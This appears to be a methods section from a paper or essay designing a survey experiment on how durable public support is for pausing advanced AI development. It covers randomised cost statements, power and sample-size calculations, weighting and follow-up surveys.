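A direct test would ask everyone the same question: "Would you support or oppose a temporary pause on developing AI systems more powerful than today's, until independent tests show that they are safe?" Before the question, respondents would read up to three sentences, each with an independent 50% chance of appearing.

| Addition | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Named cure | Experts expect the pause to delay new treatments for Alzheimer's disease by three years. |
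| Income loss | Experts expect the pause to cost the average household $1,000 a year. |
| Enforcement doubt | Experts expect some companies or countries to break the pause in secret. |

A coin toss for each of the three sentences decides whether it is included, which produces eight versions of the question, from one with no additions to one with all three. Each sentence begins in the same way, so a difference between their effects can't come from the authority of the source. When a sentence is left out, a neutral one of similar length should replace it, such as one saying when the pause would begin. Otherwise, part of the effect might come from the longer question tiring people.

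The answer options should let people show how strongly they support or oppose a slowdown. In YouGov's first poll on a pause (2023), 41% were strongly in favour and 28% somewhat in favour. Naming the benefits a slowdown would forgo might move many people from "strongly" to "somewhat" without changing the total in favour, which would be an early sign that support could weaken.

A second measure would guard against acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. Bullock and colleagues averaged responses to three statements about slowing AI, one of which opposed regulation that slows it down, so that someone who agreed with everything would not get the highest score. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 71% supported regulation that slows AI, but 37% agreed with a statement opposing it, so at least 8% must have agreed with both.

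Researchers could instead run a conjoint experiment in which pauses differ in how long they delay treatments and how much income they cost. Because each person judges many proposals, this would cheaply estimate how much income people would give up to avoid a year's delay. But choosing between two pauses doesn't show whether someone wants either, which is the question in the argument about the majority.

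### How many people it would need

Suppose support is 65% without the sentence about Alzheimer's disease and 60% with it. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the 80% power. With support levels of 0.65 and 0.60, the term in square brackets is 0.4675 and n is about 1,470, roughly twice the 770 per wording needed for a five-point margin of error. With 770 per wording, a true five-point fall would be detected only a little more than half the time.

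| Effect to detect | People per group | Groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall from 67% to 50% | 130 | 2 | 260 |
| Fall from 65% to 55% | 370 | 2 | 740 |
| Fall from 65% to 60% | 1,470 | 2 | 2,940 |
| Fall from 65% to 62% | 4,040 | 2 | 8,080 |
| Extra five-point fall when two sentences appear together | 2,950 | 4 | 11,800 |

Any pollster could afford to test the strongest version of the soft view, since 260 people are enough to detect a 17-point fall, the rough marker suggested earlier. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people, split in half, could detect a fall of about nine points. Detecting smaller effects costs more because it takes more people. Brodeur and colleagues planned for at least 394 people per group, which would reliably detect only a fall of about ten points or more in support for a pause.

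The bottom row of the table is for an interaction, the extra effect of hearing two arguments together. Suppose support is 65% with neither sentence, 60% with the cure alone, 61% with the enforcement doubt alone and 51% with both. The two sentences lower support by five and four points separately but by 14 together, so the interaction is the extra five points. The random error in all four groups adds up, so each group must be twice as large as in a simple comparison.

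Naming both benefits could also reduce support for the pause by less than the sum of their separate effects, if the same wavering supporters would stop supporting it after hearing about either one. The threshold formula allows for an interaction in either direction, depending on how close people are to changing their minds.

The full design with eight versions would need no more people than the table suggests. With 11,800 respondents, each version would go to about 1,475. To study the cure and the enforcement doubt together, researchers would combine the versions with and without the income loss, giving four groups of about 2,950. They could also compare the version that mentions only the cure with the version that mentions none of the three, since 1,475 people in each is enough to detect a five-point fall.

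Weighting would raise the number of people needed. The Economist/YouGov poll of 1,549 people had a margin of error of 3.5 points, compared with 2.5 for a simple random sample of that size, so weighting had made it about as precise as a random sample half as large. To estimate effects for the whole country with the same confidence, the experiment might need more than 20,000 people. That is a large survey, but YouGov's first pause poll was about the same size.

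### Telling a small effect from a sentence nobody believed

A result that isn't statistically significant wouldn't prove that support is durable. With 1,470 people per group, the margin of error for the difference is about 3.5 points. If the measured fall in support were one point, researchers could rule out a true fall of five points, but if it were three, they couldn't. They should therefore state in advance which range of results would support each view.

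Support might also hold up because people didn't believe that the pause would delay treatments. After the main question, researchers should ask respondents how likely they think the delay is. Asking what the text said isn't enough, because in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, readers correctly reported that the text described AI as very good or very bad for the environment, but their own opinions moved much less. Researchers should keep people who doubt the delay in the main comparison, because removing them would leave groups that differ in more than the wording they read, as removing hasty readers did in the 2024 experiment.

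*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a design that could reduce the number of participants needed. Participants gave their views on AI, read randomly chosen texts, and then gave their views again. Measuring the change in each person removes much of the variation between people. But someone who has just supported a pause may repeat the answer to seem consistent, which would make support look more durable than it is. Asking about the pause only once, after participants have read the added sentences, is safer.

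Researchers should then survey the same people again a month or two later, without repeating the added sentences. Battiston and colleagues found that the effects of their speeches faded after about two months. If a drop in support fades as quickly, it would matter less to a legislator than to a campaign in its last week.
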